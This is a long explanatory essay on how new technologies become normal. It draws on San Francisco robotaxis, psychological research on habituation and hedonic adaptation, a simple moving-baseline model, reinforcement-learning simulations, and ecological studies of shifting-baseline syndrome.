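# How new technologies become ordinary, and how fast: shifting baselines, the AI effect and the years since ChatGPT

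## What it means for a technology to become ordinary

Normalization is the process by which people come to treat something once striking as an ordinary part of life. Railways, electric light, flight and the internet all went through it, and artificial intelligence (AI) is going through it now. Some think fast normalization spares a society a good deal of shock, while others think it makes people slow to recognise a dangerous change. The disagreement is partly due to the word itself, which is easily misread. People can be used to a technology without approving of it, and their being used to it doesn't make it safe.

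Driverless taxis in San Francisco are a convenient example because journalists wrote about them at every stage. In May 2017, the experts in Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) thought it would take many years before robotaxis could share most streets and freeways with human drivers. Six years later, Waymo and Cruise had permission to run driverless cars around the clock on the city's streets, though not its freeways. An Agence France-Presse report that August, published as The Star's *From wow to new normal* (2023), described amazed tourists fumbling for their phones and locals who were used to the cars. Katherine Allen, a lawyer who had been testing Waymo's cars, said she spent about twenty minutes "freaking out" on her first ride without an employee on board, and then it felt normal, "which is weird, because it wasn't normal!" In May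 2026, Axios (2026) called the cars as much a part of the streetscape as cable cars and fog.

The tourist and the local were looking at the same car, but they had different baselines. A baseline is the reference point, drawn from experience or memory, against which a person judges whether something is unusual. The tourist expected a moving car to have a driver, and the local no longer did. So it makes little sense to ask whether a technology is normal without specifying a population, and usually a place and a date.

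Chatbots may have gone the same way, though the evidence here is one scientist's recollection rather than a measurement. In *The Ordinary World Just Quietly Became the Future*, Popov (2026) describes sitting on a bench, discussing machine consciousness with an AI system on his phone, and then catching a train. "Nobody screams," he writes. He remembers each new ability, from holding a conversation to writing code to taking part in research, as remarkable for a short while. He guesses that the wonder faded so fast because the abilities arrived inside a familiar object, a rectangle with text in it.

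### Use, approval, adjustment and understanding

Adoption means that people use a technology, but a technology can be ordinary to people who don't use it. According to state regulatory data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. California has some 39 million residents, so nearly all of them travel some other way on a given day, and most of the San Franciscans who ignore a passing robotaxi have no plans to get into one. People can also use a technology that isn't yet ordinary to them, as Allen did during the twenty minutes she was frightened.

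Acceptance means that people approve. In the same month that the locals seemed blasé, an emcee at a San Francisco concert thanked Waymo for its sponsorship and the audience booed (The Japan Times, 2023). Polling by GrowSF, a local advocacy group, found that support for autonomous vehicles rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29% (*Everybody loves Waymo*, 2025). If the reporter read the locals correctly, driverless cars were an ordinary sight before most residents approved of them. Even the later support looks weaker when a poll allows for mixed feelings. A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, republished by Mass Transit, found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. In GrowSF's 2025 figures, only 4% neither supported nor opposed them.

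Adaptation means that people, institutions or the machines themselves have adjusted so that the technology does less harm. It differs from what scholars of technology call domestication, in which households fit a new device into their routines. A device can be part of everyone's routine and still fail badly on an unusual day. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 instances someone had to retrieve a car manually. Residents had been walking past these cars for years, but their familiarity had not prepared the fleet for a blackout.

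Whether people understand a technology is a separate question. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), a survey of American consumers, 58% correctly identified what full automation is, up from 43% in 2024. But confidence remained low. Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026) reports that the survey's confidence index was 39 out of 100, the same as a year earlier and two points above 2023.

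### The usual and the proper

People confuse these things partly because the word "normal" has two senses. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, distinguish a descriptive sense, close to the statistical average, from a prescriptive one, as when a person conforms to a norm. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought this ambiguity let speakers move from fact to value without noticing. *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence* cites him in warning health professionals to think twice before using the word with patients.

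In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) tested whether people actually blend the two senses of "normal" or the word is just ambiguous. They randomly assigned 92 people, recruited online, to three groups. The first group estimated the average amount of twenty things, such as hours of television watched in a day, the second gave the ideal amount, and the third gave the "normal" amount. If "normal" just meant "average", the first and third groups should have given similar answers.

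| What people estimated | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV watched per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Times checking phone per day | 45.33 | 13.12 | 37.17 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Percentage of middle-school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |

In 14 of the 20 domains, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, whereas chance would produce this in a third of them. The average alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the normal amounts, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. The balance between the two varied by domain. The normal amount of lying was close to the ideal, the normal amount of bullying was almost the same as the average, and a normal doctor ran slightly later than an average one. A larger replication retested the six domains that did not fit the pattern,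 and three of them again did not fit. Bear and Knobe conclude that some other factor, which they had not identified, must also affect what people consider normal.

In two more studies, they looked for the same blend without using the word "normal". When 101 people rated amounts as large or small, television watching started to count as "a lot" at 3.83 hours, a little below what people thought was average, though the ideal had a much weaker effect here. When 542 people rated examples of categories, they judged a grandmother who is fond of her grandchildren and occasionally grumpy to be the most average, but rated a sweeter one who knits and tells stories as more typical.

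Those findings are correlational. To test for cause, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people a hundred pictures of stagnars for one second each, with a letter grade for how well each one hunted. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the length that earned an A was chosen at random. Participants then adjusted a slider to make a normal stagnar. Their settings followed both the lengths they had seen and the lengths that worked best, and the ideal had, if anything, more weight (0.32, against 0.23 for the average). A control group asked to make an *average* stagnar showed no such pull toward the ideal, so people were not simply misremembering the pictures. The two factors together explained only 15% of the variation in the answers. A second version, in which 389 people judged stagnars large or small, gave a similar result, but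 the experimenters had looked at the data after 150 participants, found no significant effect of the ideal, and recruited more, which they disclosed and corrected for.

The stagnar experiment shows that what people think is good affects what they think is normal. But worries about normalizing a technology concern the reverse effect, that people will come to think it is good because it is common. Bear and Knobe called the evidence for that effect limited.

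Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found across nine experiments that people judge a behaviour's moral status partly by how common it is. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, ran six studies with 2,671 people, asking for their views of a behaviour before and after telling them that either 20% or 80% of people did it. Hearing "80%" made the behaviour seem more approved of and more moral, and hearing "20%" had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Participants changed their views of what was moral for others more than their views of what was moral for themselves, and their views changed less for harmful acts than for matters of fairness or convention. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews related findings, including that children between 4 and 13 disapprove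 of a group member who listens to different music once they hear what the group usually listens to. She also cites a survey of adults in 30 European countries, whose ratings of how common a questionable act is rose along with their ratings of how justifiable it is. The causation in the survey could easily run the other way, since people who excuse tax dodging may assume that everyone does it.

So what is merely common can come to seem right, by a modest amount, and less so when the act plainly hurts someone. None of these experiments concerned a new technology, though, and the robotaxi figures do not settle whether the effect carries over. Support in San Francisco did climb after the cars became a common sight. But supporters' leading reason, in GrowSF's poll, was that the cars drive safely, which is a judgement about performance. Nationally, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends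 in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers' comfort with robotaxis declined over a period in which robotaxis went from experiment to paid service. (The thesis that AI is a "normal technology", one that will spread gradually as electricity did, uses the word in yet another way and makes no claim about what people are used to.)

### Signs that something has become ordinary

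Nobody can observe a baseline directly, so anyone who wants to date when a technology became ordinary has to look for signs of the change. Four of these signs are reasonably easy to measure, but each can be misleading.

The most obvious sign that a technology has become ordinary is that people stop talking about it. Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off* described cars that blended into traffic so well that locals barely noticed them. Researchers can track this change by counting remarks, as one group did with tweets about unusual weather. But such a count measures remarkability, meaning how likely people are to comment on something as unusual, and people can stop commenting on something they still dislike. People can also start talking about a technology again without finding it strange. The Axios newsletter that compared Waymo's cars to fog did so in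 an item headed "Your Waymo thoughts", for which the editors had invited readers' views, so the cars were still a topic of discussion.

People also move from asking what a new technology is and whether it belongs there to complaining when it lets them down. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state in July 2026 about Waymo cars that had made the holiday traffic worse, and about what could be done. A mayor might handle a bus operator in much the same way. But complaints alone are weak evidence that a technology has become ordinary. San Franciscans had plenty in August 2023, when driverless cars blocked traffic on a concert night and one got stuck in wet cement. It is more useful to compare how many complaints come from people who take the service for granted and want it to work better with how many come from people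 who object to its being there at all. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to harm. Hubbard found more of them in the third quarter of 2026, when reported collisions fell from 291 to 201.

Names can also change as a technology becomes ordinary. The new thing may lose its qualifier, or the old thing may gain one, as "guitar" became "acoustic guitar" once there were electric ones. In KSL's *Riding to Fisherman's Wharf, and nobody's behind the wheel* (2026), a visiting columnist describes a placard seen that November in the window of a car with a Lyft sticker, offering "A car with a driver and everything!" One joke is weak evidence, but this one only works on people who no longer assume that a car has a driver. Companies also rename products for reasons unrelated to what people consider normal, and many ordinary things, such as television, never changed their names.

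The last trace is forgetting. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant whom the Chronicle interviewed about its poll, recalled that people used to be very scared of elevators, and that elevators used to have drivers. For people who didn't know this, the baseline has moved so far that its earlier position is hard to imagine. Forgetting is the hardest of the four traces to measure, because researchers need a record from the time to compare with what people now say they thought. It also covers both people whose memories have faded and people who never had them, such as children and newcomers. A technology can become ordinary before people forget what came before it. Most adults in San Francisco can presumably remember when every car had a driver, and they ignore the driverless ones.

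### Two hard cases

Nearly everyone uses a phone, and many people resent it. Bear and Knobe's participants thought the average person checks a phone 45 times a day, that 13 would be ideal, and that 37 is normal, so their normal figure was nearly three times their ideal. The phone still counts as normalized, because the definition doesn't require approval. But the first of the signs fails here, because people keep talking about things they resent. They complain about screen time and distraction, and nobody asks what a phone is, so what people say is a better sign than how much they say.

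The other case is a technology that is rare but no longer surprising. Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), so most Americans still had no robotaxis on their streets. Yet in a 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA, summarised by eDriving, 74% of US drivers were already aware of robotaxis, and 53% said they would not choose to ride in one.

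Heart transplants are rare, but hospitals and newspapers treat them as routine, so rarity alone does not decide whether a technology is ordinary. A better test is what people do when they encounter it. By that test, robotaxis are normalized in San Francisco but not yet in most of the country. News reports can teach people that driverless cars exist without changing what they expect to see at the kerb. The KSL columnist, who came from Utah, had clearly heard of Waymo. He found it "surprisingly easy" to switch to a driverless cab, which took an app and a six-minute wait, but he still photographed the empty driver's seat and wrote a column about the ride.

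## Habituation and hedonic adaptation

Katherine Allen stopped being frightened by an empty driver's seat after about twenty minutes. Psychological research on habituation and hedonic adaptation could explain a change like hers. Habituation means that a response weakens as its stimulus repeats, and hedonic adaptation means that the pleasure or distress of a lasting change fades. Either can happen without the other. Almost none of the research is about technology. The habituation experiments mostly used sounds and touches, many of them on animals, and the best-known studies of hedonic adaptation are about money, injury, bereavement and work. Applying this research to chatbots or driverless cars therefore relies on analogy, which fits some cases better than others.

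### How a response fades

If someone rings a bell near a cat, the cat will probably turn its head. As the ringing goes on, it turns less often and less far, but if a mouse runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may look towards the bell once more. Davis and Egger use this example in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* to explain why habituation isn't just tiredness. The cat's muscles still work, since it will turn for a different stimulus. Its hearing works too, since the first relay in the auditory system shows the same electrical activity as before. So there must be a change specific to the bell somewhere between hearing and turning.

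Almost every organism habituates, including some with no nervous system. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives the examples of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched, and *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature that contracts. A folded plant can't photosynthesise properly and a contracted *Stentor* can't feed, so both benefit from no longer reacting to rain or mild turbulence. But a disturbance that has been harmless so far may still be the start of something dangerous.

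In 1966, Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer reviewed the experiments and listed nine features that habituation shows across species. Catharine Rankin and colleagues went back over the list in 2009 and kept it with small amendments. They also added a tenth feature, that some of the effects last for hours, days or weeks. The features that matter most here, as Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) quote them in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, are these:

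- The response falls with repetition until it levels off, often steeply at first. It falls faster when the stimulus comes more often.
- After a pause the response recovers, at least partly. With each new round of repetition and rest, it fades faster.
- Repetition still has an effect once the response has levelled off, since it can delay the later recovery.
- The weaker the stimulus, the faster the response fades. A very intense stimulus may produce no visible fading.
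- Some of the fading carries over to similar stimuli, but not all of it.
- A different stimulus, such as the mouse, can bring the old response back. This is dishabituation, and it too wears off if the mouse keeps coming.

Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues work through one explanation of the list, a model that the psychologist Allan Wagner proposed in 1981. In this model, an animal's internal representation of a stimulus is a large set of elements, each of which is at rest, active or refractory (temporarily unable to respond). In their standard example, a brief sound activates 80% of the resting elements. At each later moment, 10% of the active elements become refractory, but only 2% of the refractory ones return to rest. When the sound comes again 32 moments later, about half of the elements are still refractory, so the second response is about half the size of the first. After about 250 moments,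 nearly all the elements are at rest again and the response recovers.

That explains why the response fades within a session, but not why it stays faded the next day. The model can explain the lasting effect only if the animal associates the sound with the place where it hears it. The place then makes some of the elements refractory before any sound arrives. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to its surroundings in this way. If people are similar, a San Franciscan who ignores driverless cars at home might still stare at one on a country lane.

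The speed at which a response fades is also a poor guide to how much an animal has habituated. Davis and Egger describe experiments in which animals heard either strong or weak stimuli, and then all heard the same test stimulus. The response fell faster during training with weak stimuli, as expected from the list, but the animals trained with strong stimuli showed the larger change on the common test. Similarly, the response declined faster when stimuli came in quick succession, but stimuli at long intervals produced a greater decrease on the common test. A burst of exposure to a new device might therefore make people look used to it sooner than they are, though this is a large extrapolation from experiments on startle in rats.

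### When repetition makes the response grow

Sometimes the response to a repeated stimulus grows stronger, which psychologists call sensitization. In 1970, Philip Groves and Richard Thompson proposed that a novel or intense stimulus sets off two processes at once, one that weakens the response and one that strengthens it. The observed response is the net result. Sensitization may not last as long as habituation, so an animal can seem not to be habituating in one session and then respond much less in the next.

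Fear can keep the startle response high for longer. In experiments that Davis and Egger summarise, loud noises made animals afraid of the place where they had heard them. The animals froze when they were returned there, and their startle responses on later tests were larger. Brain lesions that reduce freezing, and drugs that reduce fear, reveal more of the long-term habituation. Götz and Janik (2011), in *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation*, likewise found that animals they startled repeatedly became more inclined to avoid the situation, even though the startle reflex usually weakens in the laboratory. So repetition doesn't reliably calm an animal, and much depends on whether the experience has taught it to be afraid.

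Habituation also depends on how the stimulus reaches its full strength. Ponce, Quintana and colleagues (2011), in *Habituation of the eyeblink response in humans*, played 110 short tones to each of two groups of people, matched for how strongly they blinked at the start. One group heard every tone at 90 decibels. The other group's tones began at 60 decibels and rose to 90 in steps of 3. By the end, the group whose tones had risen gradually blinked less than the group that had heard 90 decibels throughout. Michael Davis and Allan Wagner had found the same effect in rats in 1969. It is less certain for other responses. Ponce and colleagues acknowledge that several human studies of autonomic responses (the involuntary kind, such as changes in heart rate) had not shown it clearly.

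Of the habituation experiments described here, this one most closely matches the worry about gradual technological change. The sound rose by 30 decibels, a thousandfold increase in intensity, and people who heard it rise in small steps reacted less to the final level. But the reaction was a blink, which takes a fraction of a second and involves no opinion. People who stop reacting to driverless cars may have habituated, or they may have watched the cars for a year and concluded that they're fairly safe.

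The two explanations can be told apart in principle, because an unrelated stimulus can restore a habituated response, as the mouse did for the cat, whereas a considered judgement should change only when relevant evidence arrives. The obvious real-world cases are hard to interpret because the stimulus is also relevant evidence. If San Franciscans became warier of Waymo's cars after many stalled in the blackout, that would resemble dishabituation, but it would also be a sensible response to news about the cars.

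### Feelings that fade, and some that don't

The idea of hedonic adaptation has a different origin, in the study of judgement. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson argued that people judge a stimulus against an "adaptation level", a weighted average of past stimuli and those around them now. A suitcase, for example, feels light to someone who has been carrying anvils. Helson used a geometric average, so going from one kilogram to two matters as much as going from ten to twenty, because the ratio is the same.

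Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea of adaptation to happiness in 1971. If people judge their lives against a baseline that follows their circumstances, a rise in income will please them only until the baseline catches up. They called this the hedonic treadmill. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes the classical form of the theory, which rules out lasting changes in well-being because each person returns to a mostly hereditary "set point". This set point is the person's usual level of happiness, and it is supposed to stay fixed because the baseline moves.

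In 1978, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the famous test, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who had not won and 29 people whom accidents had left paralysed, and asked them to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and the comparison group 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend, averaging 3.33 against the comparison group's 3.82. Brickman and his colleagues thought winning had made ordinary pleasures look dull by contrast.

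The accident victims' average happiness was 2.96, clearly below the comparison group's, though people often retell the study as if the victims were as happy as everyone else. Their average was still above the middle of the scale and higher than many readers expected. The finding about the winners is also weaker than its reputation, because a study with 22 people in each group will miss a difference of half a standard deviation nearly two times in three. The study also could not show anyone adapting, because it compared different people at one moment and nobody had measured their happiness before the win or the accident.

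Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) had better data than earlier researchers. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, they surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared big winners with matched players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effect on how happy they felt was much smaller. The old result may therefore depend partly on which question the interviewer asks, since a person can stop feeling excited about the money and still judge, correctly, that life is better with it.

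Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they can measure life satisfaction both before and after an event. In one 15-year study, people who lost a job or a spouse did not, on average, return to their earlier life satisfaction, according to a review quoted in idiolect's *against commuting for plastic surgery* (2008). *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used two national panels containing 679 and 272 people who had become disabled. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years.

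In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) revised the theory in light of such results. They argued that set points can change and that people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. This leaves a much weaker but more believable claim that people adapt to many things, but only partly and at different speeds.

Noise and long commutes are two of the exceptions. The review that idiolect quotes reports that people hardly ever adapt to either. Cars and aircraft, which produce much of the noise, have been ordinary for decades, and so has commuting. If the review is right, a technology can become normal while the discomfort it causes stays about the same.

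Research on consumer goods is more relevant still, though it mostly concerns everyday purchases rather than startling inventions. Richins (2013), in *When Wanting Is Better Than Having*, found that materialistic shoppers felt more positive emotion about a product before they bought it than after. Nelson and Meyvis (2008), in *Interrupted Consumption*, found in experiments with songs, noises and a massage chair that a break made a pleasant experience more enjoyable when it resumed and an unpleasant one more irritating. This looks much like the recovery of a habituated response after a pause, but it doesn't show how long the thrill of a first conversation with a machine should last.

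### A moving baseline, worked through

A small model shows what follows if a baseline simply chases experience. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not estimate anything about real people. Call the present level of some technology x and a person's baseline b. In each period the baseline moves by a fraction a of the gap between them:

b(t+1) = b(t) + a(x(t) − b(t))

A person with a = 0.5 closes half the remaining gap every period, and one with a = 0.2 closes a fifth of it. Suppose first that the technology improves once and then stays the same. After three periods, the faster adapter has 12.5% of the original gap left and the slower one has 51%. This case describes the hedonic treadmill and the way a robotaxi stops seeming strange.

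Steady improvement leaves a lasting gap between the level and the baseline. If the level rises by g every period, each new gap is what remains of the old one plus the latest rise, or (1 − a) × gap + g. The gap stops changing when the baseline closes as much of it as progress adds, so a × gap = g and the gap settles at g/a. The table starts both people with no gap and sets g = 1.

| Periods elapsed | Gap when a = 0.5 | Gap when a = 0.2 |
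|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.46 |
| Eventually | 2 | 5 |

People in this model never get fully used to a technology that keeps improving. While progress is steady, they stay somewhat surprised, by the same amount at level 1,000 as at level 10. If progress slows, they become less surprised, even though the technology is better than it has ever been.

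The model also gives one reason why tourists and locals react so differently, which is that tourists look less often. Someone with a = 0.5 who looks at the technology and updates only every sixth period sees six steps of progress each time instead of one. The gap settles at 12 instead of 2, so this person is six times as surprised as someone who looks every period, even though both adapt by the same rule.

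So far the model has used absolute steps. If people perceive ratios, as Helson's average implies, then x should be the logarithm of the technology's level. A technology that doubles every period moves in equal steps on that scale, so exponential growth feels steady. With g equal to one doubling per period, a person with a = 0.5 stays two doublings behind for as long as the doubling continues, so the technology is always at four times the level that person takes as normal. The tones in Ponce and colleagues' experiment followed the same pattern, since each 3-decibel step roughly doubles a sound's intensity.

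For surprise to keep rising, growth has to accelerate even on the ratio scale. If the doubling time halves, g goes from 1 to 2, and the faster adapter's gap climbs from 2 to 4 before settling again. If g instead rises by 0.1 every period, the gap eventually widens by 0.1/a per period, which is 0.2 for the faster adapter and 0.5 for the slower. So if people say that AI feels no more startling than it did last year, and the model is roughly right, we can infer only that progress has not sped up much relative to their own rate of adjustment. Their reaction is not good evidence that AI has stopped improving, or even that it is improving slowly.

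The equation treats the speed a as constant, but habituation depends on the intensity, spacing and location of the stimulus. It also doesn't allow for sensitization, and the gap it calculates is not the same as what people feel or say. The results depend on a, which is hard to measure, although a study of tweets about unusual temperatures suggests that people base their sense of normal weather on roughly the last two to eight years.

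### Why a learner might need one

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether a standard that keeps moving might be useful, even though it takes away the satisfaction of whatever a person achieves. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their simple agents moved around a grid looking for food, and they tested which internal signal would help the agents find the most.

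An ordinary agent learns from the reward r alone. Dubey and colleagues let the signal be a weighted mixture of three terms:

signal = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Q is the value the agent has come to expect from an action. It rises and falls with experience, much like the moving baseline above. The second term is a form of habituation, because a reward the agent fully expects adds nothing. The third term compares every reward with ρ, a fixed aspiration level. The researchers searched through possible weights and aspiration levels and kept the best agent of each kind. They scored all the agents on the food collected, regardless of the internal signal.

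| Simulated world (7 × 7 grid) | Reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each time it finds the food, the agent restarts at a random place | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it pushed the agents to explore. Dubey and colleagues show this with a row of four squares that has food in the last one. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 finds nothing in the first square, registers −0.95, and moves on to a square whose value it has not yet lowered. The ordinary agent registers 0 in every empty square, so it wanders with no reason to prefer a new square to an old one.

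Habituation by itself helped much less. In the two worlds where the food stayed put, the expectation-only agents scored about the same as the ordinary ones, given how widely results varied between runs. They did clearly better only when the food moved. When food is always in the same square, the ordinary agent's estimate of that square's value climbs towards 100, while the estimate settles at 5 for an agent that uses comparison and at 1.04 for one that uses both terms. If the food then disappears, the ordinary agent has to unlearn a very high value and stays by the empty square for a long time, whereas an agent with a lower estimate soon leaves. So in these simulations a moving baseline was useful mainly because the world changed.

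The advantage had drawbacks. Dubey and colleagues use the internal signal as a crude measure of happiness, which they admit is a simplification. By that measure, the agents that collected the most food were moderately unhappy along the way. An aspiration level that was too high made agents so pessimistic that they learned badly. In a larger grid where food was scarce, some comparison-only agents developed a sort of aversion to the food and took needlessly long routes to it. Adding the expectation term limited this pessimism, and agents with both terms scored 130, against 103 for those with comparison alone.

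These results show that a mind built this way could learn well, but human minds may adapt for other reasons. The researchers tuned each agent to its world. In a second set of simulations, where agents only had to choose among several options with uncertain payoffs, the expectation term made so little difference that the researchers left it out.

Some evidence from people supports the link between happiness and learning. In Blain and Rutledge's *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), volunteers made choices in a task where the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability, and only the probability was worth learning about. Their happiness from moment to moment followed how far off their estimates of the probability had been. It made no difference how much a payment exceeded or fell short of what they expected. If the same holds for machines, which the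 study did not cover, a chatbot would give most pleasure while its users are still finding out what it can do, and less once they know, however useful it remains.

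## Shifting-baseline syndrome: each generation's idea of normal

People who live through a change get used to it through habituation and hedonic adaptation. A society can also get used to a change as the people who remember the earlier state die and younger people who never knew it take their place. Ecologists call this shifting-baseline syndrome, a gradual change in what people accept as normal because they have forgotten earlier conditions or never experienced them. Nearly all the evidence concerns fish, wildlife, landscapes and climate. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) argues that the idea can work across the sciences and the humanities, but its subject is still the environment, and some of the idea's assumptions don't hold for technology.

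### Fish stocks and city children

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in a 1995 essay. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measures changes against the fish stocks that existed when their careers began. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller, and these smaller stocks become the new standard. Pauly expected this to lead to unsuitable reference points and a gradual acceptance of the loss of species (Jones, 2021, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*).

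Suppose a fish stock shrinks by a quarter during each scientist's career, and each career begins when the previous one ends. After four careers, 32% of the original fish are left, but each scientist has seen a decline of only a quarter, even if all four counted accurately.

Also in 1995, the psychologist Peter Kahn and the computing scholar Batya Friedman published a study of how inner-city children saw their surroundings. The children tolerated more environmental damage than the researchers had expected, apparently because they had grown up with it. Kahn calls this environmental generational amnesia. His version of the idea applies to everyone, because it doesn't depend on comparing fish counts or other data with an official reference point.

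Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, add that the process can reinforce itself. People who accept a damaged environment as normal ask for less repair, so the damage continues and the next generation starts from an even lower baseline.

Researchers now distinguish two mechanisms. In generational amnesia, the young never knew the earlier conditions and nobody told them. For example, *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older beach-seine fishers recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. In personal amnesia, people saw the earlier conditions but have forgotten them, and they believe that things were always as they are now.

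### What would count as evidence

If a 70-year-old reports more change than a 20-year-old, the younger person may not know what the past was like, or the older one may be misremembering it. Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore proposed a test in 2009. Independent measurements must show that the environment changed, and people's perceptions must be consistent with those measurements in the way that each mechanism predicts. As Jones explains, the test separates both kinds of amnesia from two other errors.

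| Pattern | What happened | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | Conditions changed | People describe the present correctly, but only the older or more experienced know that the past was different |
| Personal amnesia | Conditions changed | People of any age describe the present correctly and think the past was the same |
| Change blindness | Conditions changed | People fail to notice, and may describe the old conditions as if they were current |
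| Memory illusion | Little changed, or not in the way people recall | People remember a change that did not happen |

Papworth's team examined three cases of their own, and only one met the criteria. Two concerned bushmeat hunters, and there was too little wildlife data to check what the hunters said. In the third, the team compared the answers of residents of a Yorkshire village with bird censuses. Older and more experienced residents were better at naming the three birds that had been most common in the past, which suggests generational amnesia. Residents who thought nothing had changed tended to name the birds that were common now, which suggests personal amnesia. However, this evidence comes from a single village, and the bird records covered only about 20 years.

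The best-known fisheries study is a 2005 survey by Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large fish had once been common. Jones objects that the team never compared the answers statistically with independent fish counts. The interviews clearly show that old and young fishers had different experiences, but they are weaker evidence about whether anyone's picture of the past was wrong, because someone who has fished for 50 years has had more chances to see a site become depleted.

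The wider literature has the same problem. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Older people had the higher baseline or perceived more change in 55 of the measures, younger people did in 9, and 13 were unclear. For fisheries and other natural resources, older people did in 22 of the 23 measures. So the age difference is very common, at least among the farmers and fishers who supplied most of the data.

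However, this count considered only the direction of each difference, so a tiny difference counted as much as a huge one. Soga and Gaston acknowledge that most of the studies lacked detailed records of past conditions, so they couldn't work out how much memory illusion had affected the results. They doubt that it mattered much, because nearly all the places really were deteriorating. None of the studies followed the same people over time. Fisheries researchers who looked for an age difference and found none may also have been less likely to publish.

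### Ten garden birds

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) designed their study, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, around Papworth's test. They compared what 330 people said about ten British birds with a long-running national survey. Over roughly four or five decades, the number of tree pipits in England had fallen by 86% and that of house sparrows by 70%, while the number of collared doves had quadrupled.

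In an online questionnaire, each person ranked the species they recognised from most to least common in their area, first for 2018 and then, from memory, for when they were 18. The researchers worked out the true order in that person's county for both dates and scored how well the person's ranking matched it each time, with 1 being a perfect match.

Older and younger people were about equally good at ranking the birds of the present. Older people were better at ranking those of the past, even though they had to think back further and more had changed since. Agreement rose by 0.007 for each year of age, so a 65-year-old would score about 0.28 higher than a 25-year-old. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence of generational amnesia.

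This result matches the pattern that Papworth's test requires, but it isn't quite what Pauly described. A 25-year-old in this study had to remember the birds of 2011, not those of 1970. The result therefore shows that younger people remembered their own recent past less accurately, whereas Pauly's claim was that people don't know what came before them. The order of the birds may also have been easier to get right in some decades than in others. When people were asked directly whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same since they were 18, older people were no more accurate than younger ones.

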